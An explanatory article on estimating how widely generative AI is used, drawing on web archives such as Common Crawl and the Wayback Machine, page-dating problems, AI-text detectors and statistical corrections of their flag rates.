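# Dating and tracking AI adoption through web archives and platform data

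## What counts as adoption and what a trace can show

Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, came into wide use after November 2022, and nobody kept a register of who adopted it. Researchers have tried to reconstruct its spread from traces such as chatbot-like wording on a web page, a note in a software project that an AI tool wrote part of the code, or an entry in a company's usage log. Much of this work relies on web archives, which are dated collections of copies of web pages. The two main sources are the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected copies since 2008 and adds a new round about once a month. By comparing copies from different dates, researchers can in principle work out when AI writing appeared in some part of the web and how quickly it spread.

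Estimates of how much web content is AI-written so far differ by a factor of five. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language web pages in July 2026, in the Pew Research Center data essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the share at about 24% for pages in all languages one month later. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, put it at about 35% for websites newly published in mid-2025. The marketing agency Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, estimated it at 50% for new English-language articles.

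Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team counted. The 10% and 24% figures include older pages, such as those from 2014, in the denominator, which can only lower the percentages. The 35% and 50% figures cover new material, so they exclude those pages. Graphite also kept only articles and listicles (articles in the form of a list), while Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with very little text.

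### Units of adoption

Adoption means that people or organisations start using generative AI. It can be measured in different units, usually people, firms, documents or words, and these measures can change independently. If one employee uses a chatbot at each of ten firms with ten employees, all of the firms have adopted AI but only 10% of the people have. An operator who sets up a script to publish ten thousand AI-written product reviews greatly increases the document count but adds only one person. When a million people ask a chatbot what to cook for dinner, the person count rises by up to a million, with few, if any, documents added.

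Whatever the unit, whether someone uses AI is a separate question from how much. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, and about half reported using chatbots. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* breaks this down by frequency: 25% use them several times a week or less, 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly. A yes-or-no measure counts that last 4% the same as a person who asks one question a month. It can also stop rising while the amount of use keeps growing for years.

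Reading an unrequested AI summary above search results is a weak form of adoption, if it is adoption at all, but counting it would make the reported adoption rate much higher. In the same survey, six in ten adults said they read these summaries, more than said they use a chatbot, and another 10% were not sure whether they had.

### Traces and their appeal

A trace is a record that AI use leaves behind and that was not made to measure that use. It can be a published paragraph, a commit (a recorded change to a program's source code) or a line in a server log. A survey answer about AI use is not a trace, because it is collected to measure that use.

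The main advantage of traces is that researchers can still collect them for past dates. In 2026 Pew's researchers could draw 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl rounds going back to January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT existed. They could not go back and put a new survey question to people in 2021. Pew changed its chatbot question in 2026. Earlier rounds asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots, so the older answers are not exactly comparable with the new ones. With an archive, researchers can also apply a new method to old data. Graphite first used one detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote or edited a text. When it later averaged three detectors, it also redid the earlier quarters, and the estimates came out 3.3 percentage points lower on average.

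Traces are also cheap. Common Crawl's data is free to download, and Visokay and colleagues scored 5.1 million pages with an openly available detector. But the commercial detector they used as a check charges by the word, and they ran it on only 20,100 of their archived pages.

Finally, traces do not depend on what people say about themselves, which matters wherever people have a reason to hide their AI use or fail to notice it. But wording, while decent evidence about a large collection of texts, is poor evidence about whether one writer used AI. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the case was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described it.

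### Stock share and flow share

The stock share is the share of all pages available at a given date that contain AI text. The flow share is the share of pages published in a given period that contain AI text. Suppose a web has 800 pages at the end of 2022, none of them with AI text, and then gains 100 pages a year and loses none.

| Year | New pages | New pages with AI text | Flow share | All pages | All pages with AI text | Stock share |
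|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| 2025 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1,100 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 2026 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1,200 | 140 | 11.7% |

The AI share of new pages (the flow column) levelled off in 2024. The AI share of all pages (the last column) was still rising in 2026, and it will keep rising towards 40% for decades as the old pages become a smaller part of the total. Someone who saw only the last column would mistake this rise for continued growth in the AI share of new writing.

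In general the stock share is a weighted average of past flow shares. If $n_t$ is the number of pages from period $t$ that are still online at date $T$, and $f_t$ is the flow share in period $t$, then

$$\text{stock share at } T = \frac{\sum_{t \le T} n_t f_t}{\sum_{t \le T} n_t}.$$

On the real web, old pages disappear, which makes the stock share rise faster. People also rewrite old pages. If a dentist has a chatbot redo a home page from 2015, AI text enters the stock without any new page entering the flow.

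Pew's data show the same gap on real pages. In the July 2026 crawl, the detector flagged 10% of all sampled pages, but 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. It flagged about 1% of pages in crawls from before the release, probably by mistake. The three figures are consistent if roughly a quarter of the sampled pages date from after the release, with older pages lowering the overall rate. This estimate is rough because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, and those pages are not a random subset of the web.

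### AI-generated and AI-assisted text

AI-generated text is written entirely by a language model. AI-assisted text is human text that a model has substantially edited or partly written. The boundary is blurry, and each team drew it in a different place. Dolezal and colleagues used a detector with three classes (AI-generated, AI-assisted and human) and combined the first two to get their 35% figure. Visokay and colleagues counted anything "generated with or revised by language models". Bestvater and colleagues used a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated) and counted every page at 0.2 or above.

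Graphite counts articles that are "primarily AI-generated", a standard that is partly stricter than Pew's. With two of its three detectors, an article qualifies when the AI portion is larger than the human portion, although one of the two counts AI-assisted passages as AI. With the third, GPTZero, any article labeled "AI" or "Mixed" qualifies. A page with one machine-edited section might therefore count for Pew but not for Graphite.

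This matters more if mixed writing is common. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cautioned that many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI in origin. But in Graphite's sample, GPTZero labelled 6.4% of articles "Mixed", and Pangram, another of the three detectors, found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. Perhaps people who write web articles tend to use AI for all of the text or none of it. Or detectors may label mixed text as entirely human or entirely AI. Graphite did not test its detectors on AI drafts that a person had reworked, so its figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

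The classes "human" and "AI-generated" describe only who or what worded a text. If a journalist does all her research with a chatbot but writes every sentence herself, the result is human text. Text that a model phrased for a shopkeeper is AI-generated, even if he knew exactly what he wanted to say.

### The dividing line of November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and studies of AI text usually compare text from before and after that day or one near it. Capable language models existed earlier, but using one generally took programming skill or a product built on top of it, while ChatGPT needed only a web browser.

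The date also lets researchers estimate how often a detector mistakes human writing for machine writing. If almost nobody published machine-written text before it, then nearly every older page that the detector flags is an error. Graphite ran this test on 15,700 articles from January 2020 to November 2022. Visokay and colleagues used an earlier cutoff, January 2022, when the GPT-3.5 series, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, came into use.

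"Almost nobody" is a slightly shaky assumption. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were already using GPT-3, an earlier model, in March 2021, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, or nine million pages at 500 words each. Most of this output cannot have become web pages. The customers that OpenAI described used GPT-3 to summarise customer feedback, write dialogue for a fictional character and answer search queries. But some did reach the public, such as an article in The Guardian mentioned in AI Business' *GPT-3 milestone marks change of focus for text generation models*. If, for illustration, one word in a hundred ended up on a public page, that would make 33 million pages a year, about 2% of the 1.6 billion pages with enough text to analyse in an average Common Crawl round. Common Crawl would have caught only some of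 them, but the volume is not obviously too small to matter next to Pew's 1% of early flags.

Visokay and colleagues treat this early text as negligible, and in their check the commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from 2019 to 2021. However, Dolezal and colleagues found that Pangram 3 failed to detect the output of two old completion models, which continue a given text instead of answering a request. If version 4 also misses such output, its low count is weak evidence that text of that kind was rare.

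Dolezal and colleagues do not consider the gap a major concern, since people reached such models mostly through programming interfaces and had little reason to keep using them after ChatGPT. That seems right for estimates of the AI share in 2025 or 2026. At worst, those estimates will be a little low, because a researcher who mistakes early AI text for detector error will subtract too much from the later figures. The gap matters more for dating the start of adoption, because a method that counts every early flag as an error and uses detectors that mainly recognise chatbot prose will put the start around 2022 almost regardless of when adoption began.

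### The diffusion curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped path over time, called the diffusion curve. A few people adopt the technology first, then many do in a short time, and then growth slows because the remaining people are slow or unwilling to adopt it. Three quantities describe most of the curve: when it starts, how fast it climbs, and the ceiling at which it flattens.

Graphite's series, which starts with ChatGPT's release, is close to a textbook adoption curve. Primarily AI-generated articles made up 36% of new articles after 12 months and 48% after 24, and the share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. If 50% is the ceiling, the share rose more than 70% of the way there in the first year. Graphite guesses that it levelled off because publishers found that such articles do poorly in search engines. If so, the ceiling depends on how search engines rank pages and could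 move when the rankings change.

A curve describes one unit and one population, and curves for others may have a different shape. Visokay and colleagues found that the stock share of the whole crawlable web rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year since then. That acceleration is hard to reconcile with a plateau across the whole web. In the imaginary web above, a flat flow share makes the stock share rise ever more slowly. For the stock share to rise faster, the flow share must be rising somewhere outside Graphite's articles, new pages must be replacing old ones faster, or owners must be rewriting their old pages.

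The ceiling is even harder to estimate for people. Of the US adults who do not use chatbots, 5% told Pew that they were highly likely to start within a year, and 16% that they were somewhat likely. If everyone in both groups did start, the share of adults who use chatbots would rise from about half to about 60%, though people are not especially good at predicting their own habits.

### What text traces cannot see

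Published text shows only AI use that ends in publication, and much use does not. Gottfried and colleagues found that about four in ten US adults search for information with chatbots and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work; one in ten turn to them for emotional support. Very little of this would show up in a crawl. A lawyer who has a model summarise a contract, or an analyst who has it check a spreadsheet, comes away with a decision and perhaps a private note. Unpublished drafts, emails and internal memos are invisible too.

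Usage data suggest that text on the web comes from a fairly small and shrinking share of ChatGPT use. In OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which uses data from 2025, 49% of messages count as "Asking", where the user wants information or clarification. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of use while seeking information grew from 14% to 24%. Much of the writing is drafting and editing communications, which mostly go to one recipient. Total use could therefore keep growing long after a measure based on web text had levelled off.

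Public data also has gaps. Crawlers cannot reach content behind logins or inside apps, and Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with under 500 characters of text, about 80 English words, because detectors are unreliable on short passages. That removes most social media posts, comments and reviews. Text detectors also miss images, and multimedia reached 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the release of a new image model in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

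Usage logs record much that published text leaves out, including private questions, but they are also incomplete. The message data OpenAI released for September 2026 cover individual ChatGPT accounts but exclude enterprise customers and Codex, the company's coding tool, so they probably understate business and technical use.

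## How web archives choose and date their pages

Bestvater et al. and Visokay et al. took their pages from Common Crawl, while Dolezal et al. used the Wayback Machine. Both archives find pages largely by following links, so they are not random samples of the web, and a page that few others link to may enter late or not at all. The date on an archived page is when the archive copied it, which can be years after the text was written.

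### How Common Crawl chooses pages

A crawler is a program that requests web pages and saves the responses. It can only request addresses it already has. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) describe how the Common Crawl Foundation, where they work, chooses which addresses to crawl. Each round starts with the database from the previous round. The software ranks the candidates by harmonic centrality, which is high for a site that many others can reach in a few links. The operators also limit how much the crawler takes from each host (a server name such as news.example.com) and decide when to drop an address.

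One round takes in two to three billion addresses. To work out how much of the reachable web that is, Paris and colleagues treat the web as an urn full of balls. In each round the crawler draws a fraction $c$ of the balls, and then new balls replace a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the old ones. The share of one round's addresses that turn up again $\Delta t$ rounds later is then

$$g(\Delta t) = c\,\alpha^{\Delta t}.$$

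With $c = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, for example, 45% would return in the next round and 14% twelve rounds later.

Common Crawl's data for 2020 to 2025 do not fit this simple version. No single pair of values explains both how many domains keep returning and how many new ones keep appearing. The fit is much better if a fraction $\kappa$ of domains is permanent and the crawler visits all of them every time:

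$$g(\Delta t) = \kappa + (1-\kappa)\,c\,\alpha^{\Delta t}.$$

The estimate for $\kappa$ is about 0.4. So roughly four in ten domains form a stable, well-linked core, and the others come and go.

The pages in Common Crawl change far more from crawl to crawl than the domains do. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, compared a crawl from August 2019 with one from September 2023 and reports that they shared less than 0.4% of their pages. Researchers can therefore follow many organisations through Common Crawl for years, but they usually cannot follow a single page for that long.

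The rounds also don't come exactly once a month. In 2021 and 2022 the gap between them varied from two weeks to two months, and twelve consecutive rounds could cover from 0.9 to 2.1 years. Only five of the rounds that Visokay and colleagues used fall between the start of 2022 and the release of ChatGPT. Because of the gaps alone, an estimate from these data of when AI writing began can be off by a couple of months.

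### What Common Crawl publishes

For each round, Common Crawl publishes WARC files with the full response from every server, including the page's code, and WET files with only the text. Bestvater and colleagues used both because publication dates are in the code and a detector needs the text. The September 2023 round had 3.4 billion successful fetches, stored in 90,000 WARC files totaling 98 terabytes compressed.

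Few researchers can process that much, but they can pick pages from the index and download only those. The index has one line per fetch, which gives the address, the time of capture to the second, the status code (200 for success, 404 for a missing page), the file type, the language and a digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. The line also gives the record's position in the WARC files, so the record can be downloaded on its own. Researchers can also use one of the 100 segments into which each round is split. Thompson compared the mix of file types in single segments with the mix in the whole round and found rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.97, so most segments are decent 1% samples, but some are clearly better than others.

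Common Crawl also publishes a web graph, a map of which domains link to which. Visokay and colleagues used it to sort domains into six tiers by PageRank, another measure of how well linked a domain is. In August 2026 the top tier held 0.001% of domains but 2.7% of the pages with enough text to analyse. The two lowest tiers, which include many small-business and personal sites, held 99% of domains and 70.5% of such pages. A simple random sample of pages contains few from the top tier, so the team took every domain in that tier, sampled domains from the other tiers, and used weights to restore the true proportions.

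### How the Wayback Machine collects pages

The Wayback Machine's own crawler visits sites at varying intervals, and any user can ask the archive to save a page (*Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media*, 2018). Other organisations have also donated crawls. This mixture caused problems for Holzmann, Nejdl and Anand (2016) when they studied 18 years of German websites in *The Dawn of Today's Popular Domains*. The crawling strategy had changed over time and the resulting bias was hard to reconstruct, so they studied the most popular domains instead of a random sample.

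The archive covers popular sites best. *PixelConfig* (2026), a study of Meta's tracking code on websites, attributes this to a snowball-like process in which the crawlers find content through links from other sites. By April 2023 the archive held 590,889 captures of the home page of example.com, a domain reserved for use in documentation. But 22% of the addresses sampled in *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025) had a single capture.

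The archive lists its captures in the CDX index, which, like Common Crawl's index, has one line per capture. The lines are sorted by address, not date, so a researcher can easily look up when the archive first saved a given page, but cannot look up all the pages it first saved in March 2024.

### Sampling by first capture

Garg and colleagues worked from a sample of the Internet Archive's full index, which had 1.75 trillion lines. The Archive gave them a file containing every 6,000th line, which it keeps to speed up searches. This yielded 285 million distinct addresses. Many were for images or scripts, so the team kept only addresses whose endings suggested web pages, and set the most popular domains aside for later. Looking up the first capture of each of the remaining 107 million addresses took about 29 days. The team kept the 92 million whose file type was an ordinary web page and grouped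 them by year of first capture, as a stand-in for the year of creation.

Large sites would still have swamped the sample. Google alone had 1.8 million addresses in it. For a domain with $N$ addresses in a given year, the team therefore kept

$$\min\left(N,\ \mathrm{round}(K \log N + C)\right),$$

where $C$ was 1 and $K$ was a number between 1 and 5, chosen to leave about a million addresses per year. Because a logarithm grows so slowly, Google ended up with 459 addresses and Wikipedia with 439, though Google had started with twelve times as many. Each domain's home page went in first, followed by a random choice of its deeper pages. For the sparse early years the team added home pages that they derived from deeper links. At the other extreme, nearly 70% of domains had only one address, and in most years the team threw out 90% of those. The final sample has 27.3 million addresses and 3.8 billion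 captures from 1996 to 2021.

Dropping tiny domains makes sense for a history of the web that people visited, but it is less suitable for measuring AI text, which is most common on the least-linked domains. Dolezal and colleagues changed this part of the method. They kept at most one address per host, aimed for 10,000 addresses per month, and excluded addresses more than three levels deep. They analysed the first capture of each address, which had to be a working page. Because each host contributes at most one address, their estimate is closer to a share of websites than a share of pages. A content farm with a million machine-written articles on one host counts the same as a florist with a single page. It is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the AI share relative to a count of pages.

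Taking every 6,000th line favours pages with many captures, and neither team corrected for this. A page with 600 captures has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the file, while a page with one capture has a one-in-6,000 chance. Dolezal and colleagues used a file from May 2025. By then, a page first saved in August 2022 had had almost three years to accumulate captures, and a page from April 2025 only a few weeks. The earlier months in their series therefore probably lean more towards popular pages than the later ones do. If popular pages contain less AI text, this shift would make the measured rise somewhat too steep, but it cannot explain a rise from about zero to 35%.

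### Four dates for one page

An archived page can have up to four dates, each subject to different errors: the publication date the site states, the Last-Modified date the server sends, the date of the first capture, and the date of the capture the researcher analyses.

Where it exists, the stated publication date is the most direct of these. *ReGKG-2025* (2026), which rebuilt a missing stretch of a news database from archived pages, took dates from several places in each page's code, including structured data blocks, and used fallback methods when those were empty. News articles usually have such a date, but a plumber's home page rarely does, which helps explain why Bestvater and colleagues found one on only 10% to 15% of pages. If someone rewrites an old article without changing the date, the date is too early for the current text. Some sites also refresh the date after a trivial edit,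 which makes old text look new.

Servers may send a Last-Modified date with a page. Thompson wanted to use it to see further back than Common Crawl goes, since a single recent round contains pages that last changed in the 1990s. About 17% of successful responses had the date, both in 2019 and in a sample from 2023. But most of the dates in the 2023 sample were from the day of the crawl. Of the dated pages the crawler fetched on the two main days, 53% had a date that matched the time of the fetch to the second, and 70% had one within three seconds of it. These servers build the page when a visitor asks for it and report that moment as the last change. When the date is wrong, it is therefore usually too late, often by years.

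The last-modified date can also be too early. In the 2019 round, about 365,000 pages had a last-modified time of exactly 04:29:37 on 24 April 2005. They came from more than 31,000 domains, mostly in Russia and neighbouring countries. Thompson could not find the cause and removed them. A dating method that relies on this field needs to check for such spikes, and probably has to discard every date within a few seconds of the crawl.

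The date of first capture is useful because every archived page has one. Apart from rare clerical errors (one Belgian site had a capture dated 1979, before the web existed), it cannot be earlier than the page itself. But it can be much later, and many pages were never captured. Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012), in *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, looked for copies of 4,000 addresses in public archives and search engine caches. They found none for 9% of the addresses from a hand-edited web directory and 65% of those from a link-shortening service. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that the Wayback Machine had a date for only 22.7% of one million image addresses from an AI training set.

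If an archive first captures a page long after it was published, the page counts as new in estimates of the flow share. Suppose a fifth of the addresses the archive first saved in some month were human-written pages from before 2022. A true flow share of 44% would then be measured as 35%. A site that moves its articles to new addresses causes the same problem, because each article gets a new first capture.

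Of the four dates, only the date of the analysed capture is almost always accurate. It shows that the text was on the page at that moment, and so was written no later than that, but not how much earlier it was written. This is not a drawback for the stock share, which describes what was online during the crawl, and the median round in the data of Visokay and colleagues took only 13 days.

### One page under each dating rule

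Consider a page that a company publishes in 2019, with that year in its code. An archive first captures it in 2021. In 2024 an employee has a chatbot rewrite it and leaves the stated date as it is, and in 2026 the archive captures it again. A detector that makes no mistakes would give these results:

| Dating rule | Copy analysed | Year assigned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated publication date | 2026 | 2019 | AI text three years before ChatGPT |
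| Last-Modified, if the server reports the real edit | 2026 | 2024 | AI text, correctly dated |
| Last-Modified, if the server builds pages on request | 2026 | 2026 | AI text, two years late |
| First capture | 2021 | 2021 | Human text |
| Capture analysed | 2021 | 2021 | Human text |
| Capture analysed | 2026 | 2026 | AI text, present by 2026 |

Only a reliable Last-Modified date gives the right year, and few pages have one. A researcher who dated the page by its first capture but analysed the 2026 copy would make the largest error, because the company would seem to have used a chatbot in 2021.

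Neither published flow estimate would count the rewrite of this page. If the page were in the July 2026 sample of Bestvater and colleagues, it would add to their overall AI share but not to their figure for pages published after ChatGPT's release, because its stated date is 2019. Dolezal and colleagues would exclude it entirely, since they kept only addresses that the archive first captured in 2022 or later.

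A researcher who analyses both copies learns that the AI text appeared between 2021 and 2026. More captures narrow that window. Two captures with the same digest in the index have identical content, so the researcher needs to download only one. If a page has a changing element, such as a visitor counter or today's date, the digest changes at every visit, and the researcher has to compare the text itself.

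### What is missing

Common Crawl has little content from behind logins or paywalls or from inside apps. Some public pages are archived nearly empty because many sites now send a bare frame and let the visitor's browser load the content with a script. Garg and colleagues point out that an archived Twitter page may hold only that frame. Other sites show crawlers something different from what they show people. The 500-character minimum removes many of the empty pages, along with menus and login screens. Visokay and colleagues could use 58% of the 194.9 billion captures that Common Crawl made between January 2019 and August 2026.

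Coverage also depends on language. An earlier study that Garg and colleagues cite found archived copies for 72% of English pages but only 53% of Arabic and 33% of Korean ones.

Old pages are missing from recent crawls simply because most of them no longer exist. According to Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), about 65% of 27.3 million addresses sampled from the Wayback Machine were dead in 2023. If a page from 2015 appears in a 2026 crawl, somebody has probably kept paying for and maintaining its site. Such sites may also be the most likely to have had their text updated with AI.

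Some site owners turn crawlers away by listing them in a file called robots.txt or by having the server refuse their requests. Publishers who object to AI training have a clear reason to block Common Crawl, because most open training datasets for language models draw on it. They also have reason to block the Internet Archive, because its Wayback copies contain the same articles.

A missing copy does not prove that a site blocked the crawler. *PixelConfig* compared live pages with their latest Wayback copies for 1,000 popular websites and 1,000 health websites, and attributed the gaps in the tracking code mostly to limits of the archiving process. News publishers may well behave differently because their articles are worth more as training data.

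Common Crawl saves the robots.txt files it fetches, about 90 million in the September 2023 round, and the error messages from failed requests. A researcher could use these files to count how many sites in each round exclude the crawler, and to check more directly whether they are the ones with little AI text.

### When coverage changes

A constant gap in an archive's coverage distorts the estimated level of AI adoption but not necessarily its trend. If every crawl misses paywalled articles, the AI share describes only the web without paywalls, but it can still show when AI writing took off there. A gap that grows or shrinks can distort the trend as well.

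Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages, of which 200 are news articles and 800 are other pages. If 5% of the news articles and 25% of the other pages contain AI text, the overall share is 21%. If every news site then blocks the crawler, the share rises to 25%, which would look like growing adoption on a chart even though nobody has changed how they write.

First captures have a different version of this problem. In the archive above, a fifth of the "new" addresses are really old human-written pages, so a true flow share of 44% shows up as 35%. If a donated crawl of old websites raises that fifth to two fifths for one month, the measured share drops to 26%, then recovers the next month. An analyst might mistake the dip for a brief decline in publishers' use of AI.

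Some shifts of this kind can be measured, and those that Visokay and colleagues examined are fairly small. Pages of 300 words or more rose from 49% to 54% of usable pages between their first and last rounds. Detectors do better on longer texts, so this alone makes AI text look more common. But if a detector caught 90% of AI text on long pages and 60% on shorter ones, the extra long pages would raise its overall catch rate by only about 1.5 percentage points, which would add less than half a point to an AI share of 24%. The two least-linked tiers of domains also grew as a share of pages, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 21.7-point rise in AI text since December 2021.

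These checks only find changes in characteristics that the researchers recorded. They could miss blocking by news publishers, because a newspaper and a software company can have the same language, page length, domain ending and link tier. If the newspaper leaves the archive, weights based on those four characteristics let the software company's pages stand in for the newspaper's.

One remedy is to follow a fixed set of domains that appear in every round. This removes the effect of sites entering and leaving, but the qualifying domains come mostly from the well-linked core, where AI text is rarer, and the set excludes any site founded after the first round. Another remedy is to estimate coverage itself. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) used the urn model to do this for an archive of German academic websites and found that a single crawl reached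 about 46% of the addresses it could have reached. Its method cannot yet distinguish a growing web from a crawler that is falling behind.

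## How detector results become estimates of AI use

An archive supplies dated pages but no record of who or what wrote them. Researchers therefore run the pages through a detector and measure the share it flags. This flag rate can differ from prevalence, the true share of pages with AI text, because every detector misses some AI text and flags some human text. With the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured, a flag rate of 25% on English pages could mean a prevalence anywhere from 21% to 33%.

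### Trained classifiers

Most of the recent web studies use a trained classifier, a neural network that has learned from labelled examples of human and AI text. To train Pangram, a commercial detector of this kind, Emi and Spero (2024, *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*) had a language model write a counterpart to each human text on the same subject, so that the network could not tell the two apart by subject alone. They then looked for human texts that the network wrongly flagged, and trained it again on those texts and their AI counterparts.

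That design treats every text as either human or AI. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, trained a classifier to estimate how heavily AI has edited a text. They collected human reviews, stories, news and educational web articles from before 2022 and had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit them. The 303 editing instructions ranged from fixing mistakes to making a text more descriptive. For an original text $x$ and its edited version $y$, the training target was

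$$\Delta(x,y) = 1 - \mathrm{sim}(x,y),$$

where sim is the similarity of the two texts. The team tried two measures of similarity. One compares numerical summaries of the texts' meaning, and the other counts how many phrases in the edited text have a close match in the original. The network sees only $y$ and learns to predict $\Delta$. This makes it usable on archived pages, where nobody has the draft that the owner pasted into a chatbot.

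As a check, three people who read a lot of AI text picked the heavier edit in each of a set of pairs. Their choices agreed moderately well with both measures (about 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Pangram has released two small versions of the EditLens models that run on a laptop. Visokay et al. and Bestvater et al. both used Pangram's open release for their main estimates. The company's commercial detector, Pangram 4, makes fewer mistakes but costs 5 cents per 100 words, according to The Decoder. At that price, scoring 5.1 million pages of 400 words each would cost about $1 million.

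### Perplexity ratios

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, built a detector that needs no labelled AI text. Binoculars relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text $s$ made up of $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the log-perplexity under model 1 is

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_1(s) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_1(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

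where $p_1(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that model 1 gave to the token that actually came next. Language models tend to pick likely words, so their output usually has lower perplexity than human text.

Perplexity alone fails to identify AI text when the prompt asks for something odd. In one test, GPT-4 wrote about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Falcon, the open model used for scoring, gave the result a higher perplexity than the average human text. The combination of words would have been easy to predict from the prompt, but a detector doesn't have access to it.

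Binoculars therefore divides the log-perplexity by a second quantity, the log of the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to a closely related model:

$$B(s) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_1(s)}{\log \text{X-PPL}_{1,2}(s)}, \qquad \log \text{X-PPL}_{1,2}(s) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v} p_1(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p_2(v \mid x_{<i}).$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. An unusual subject makes the next word hard for both models to predict, which raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction. A human writer's word choices mostly raise the top, so a low score points to AI. The capybara text scored 0.73, well below the cutoff of 0.901. In the team's tests, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000.

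### Performance on benchmarks and on web pages

Commercial detectors now catch nearly all AI text that comes from a simple prompt. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words from three leading models. Each detector missed 1% or less. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. When the researchers gave a model five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, including about a quarter of the scientific ones.

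Jabarian and Imas (2025) found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that Pangram's error rates were near zero, while free, open-source detectors flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-generated.

Two good detectors can disagree about many individual texts and still give similar totals. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI. At the same rates of disagreement, if Pangram flagged 10% of the articles in a large collection, GPTZero would flag 9.6%, although the two would disagree on about one article in 25.

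The open detectors that Visokay and colleagues could run on millions of pages are weaker. On RAID, a benchmark of mostly 2023-era AI text, open Pangram detected 72.0% of the English AI texts and Binoculars detected 72.7%. But on AITDNA, a benchmark with 258 essays and scientific texts that people wrote with current models, open Pangram detected 94% of those texts and Binoculars detected 34%.

Binoculars did even worse on real web pages. In the latest crawls, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged, and the team's analysis put its performance there close to chance. Open Pangram flagged far fewer pages in crawls from before 2022, so most of its recent flags probably reflect a real change in the text rather than errors. A high benchmark score evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector works on web pages.

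### Correcting the flag rate

If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can work back from the flag rate to prevalence. Let $p$ be the prevalence, $s$ the sensitivity (the share of AI pages that the detector flags) and $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of human pages that it flags). The overall flag rate $F$ then has two parts, correct flags on AI pages and false flags on human pages:

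$$F = p\,s + (1-p)\,f.$$

Subtracting $f$ from both sides gives $F - f = p\,(s - f)$, and so

$$p = \frac{F - f}{s - f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. The table shows the correction for a flag rate of 25%, using error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for open Pangram.

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Estimated prevalence |
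|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (English-only pages) | 72.5% | 30% |
| 4.5% | 66% | 33% |
| 4.5% | 100% | 21% |
| 28.5% (bilingual pages) | 72.5% | −8% |

The sensitivity of 72.5% is the average for fully AI-generated English text. The values of 66% and 100% are the lowest and highest that the team found on any single benchmark when it counted all text with some AI involvement. The average excludes benchmark texts that resemble open Pangram's training data, on which the detector performs almost perfectly. Including them would raise the sensitivity to 89.9% and lower the estimated prevalence to 24%.

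The negative value in the last row is impossible. It arises because open Pangram flags 28.5% of bilingual pages even when none contain AI text, so a flag rate of 25% is lower than error alone should produce. A researcher who gets such a result has either applied the wrong false-positive rate or used a sample so small that chance pushed the flag rate below that rate.

Some studies subtract the false-positive rate $f$ from the flagged share $F$ but ignore AI text that the detector misses. This gives a lower bound on the true AI share $p$, because $F - f = p\,(s-f)$ cannot exceed $p$, where $s$ is the share of AI text the detector catches. Graphite corrects for false positives only, while Bestvater and colleagues and Dolezal and colleagues report uncorrected flag rates.

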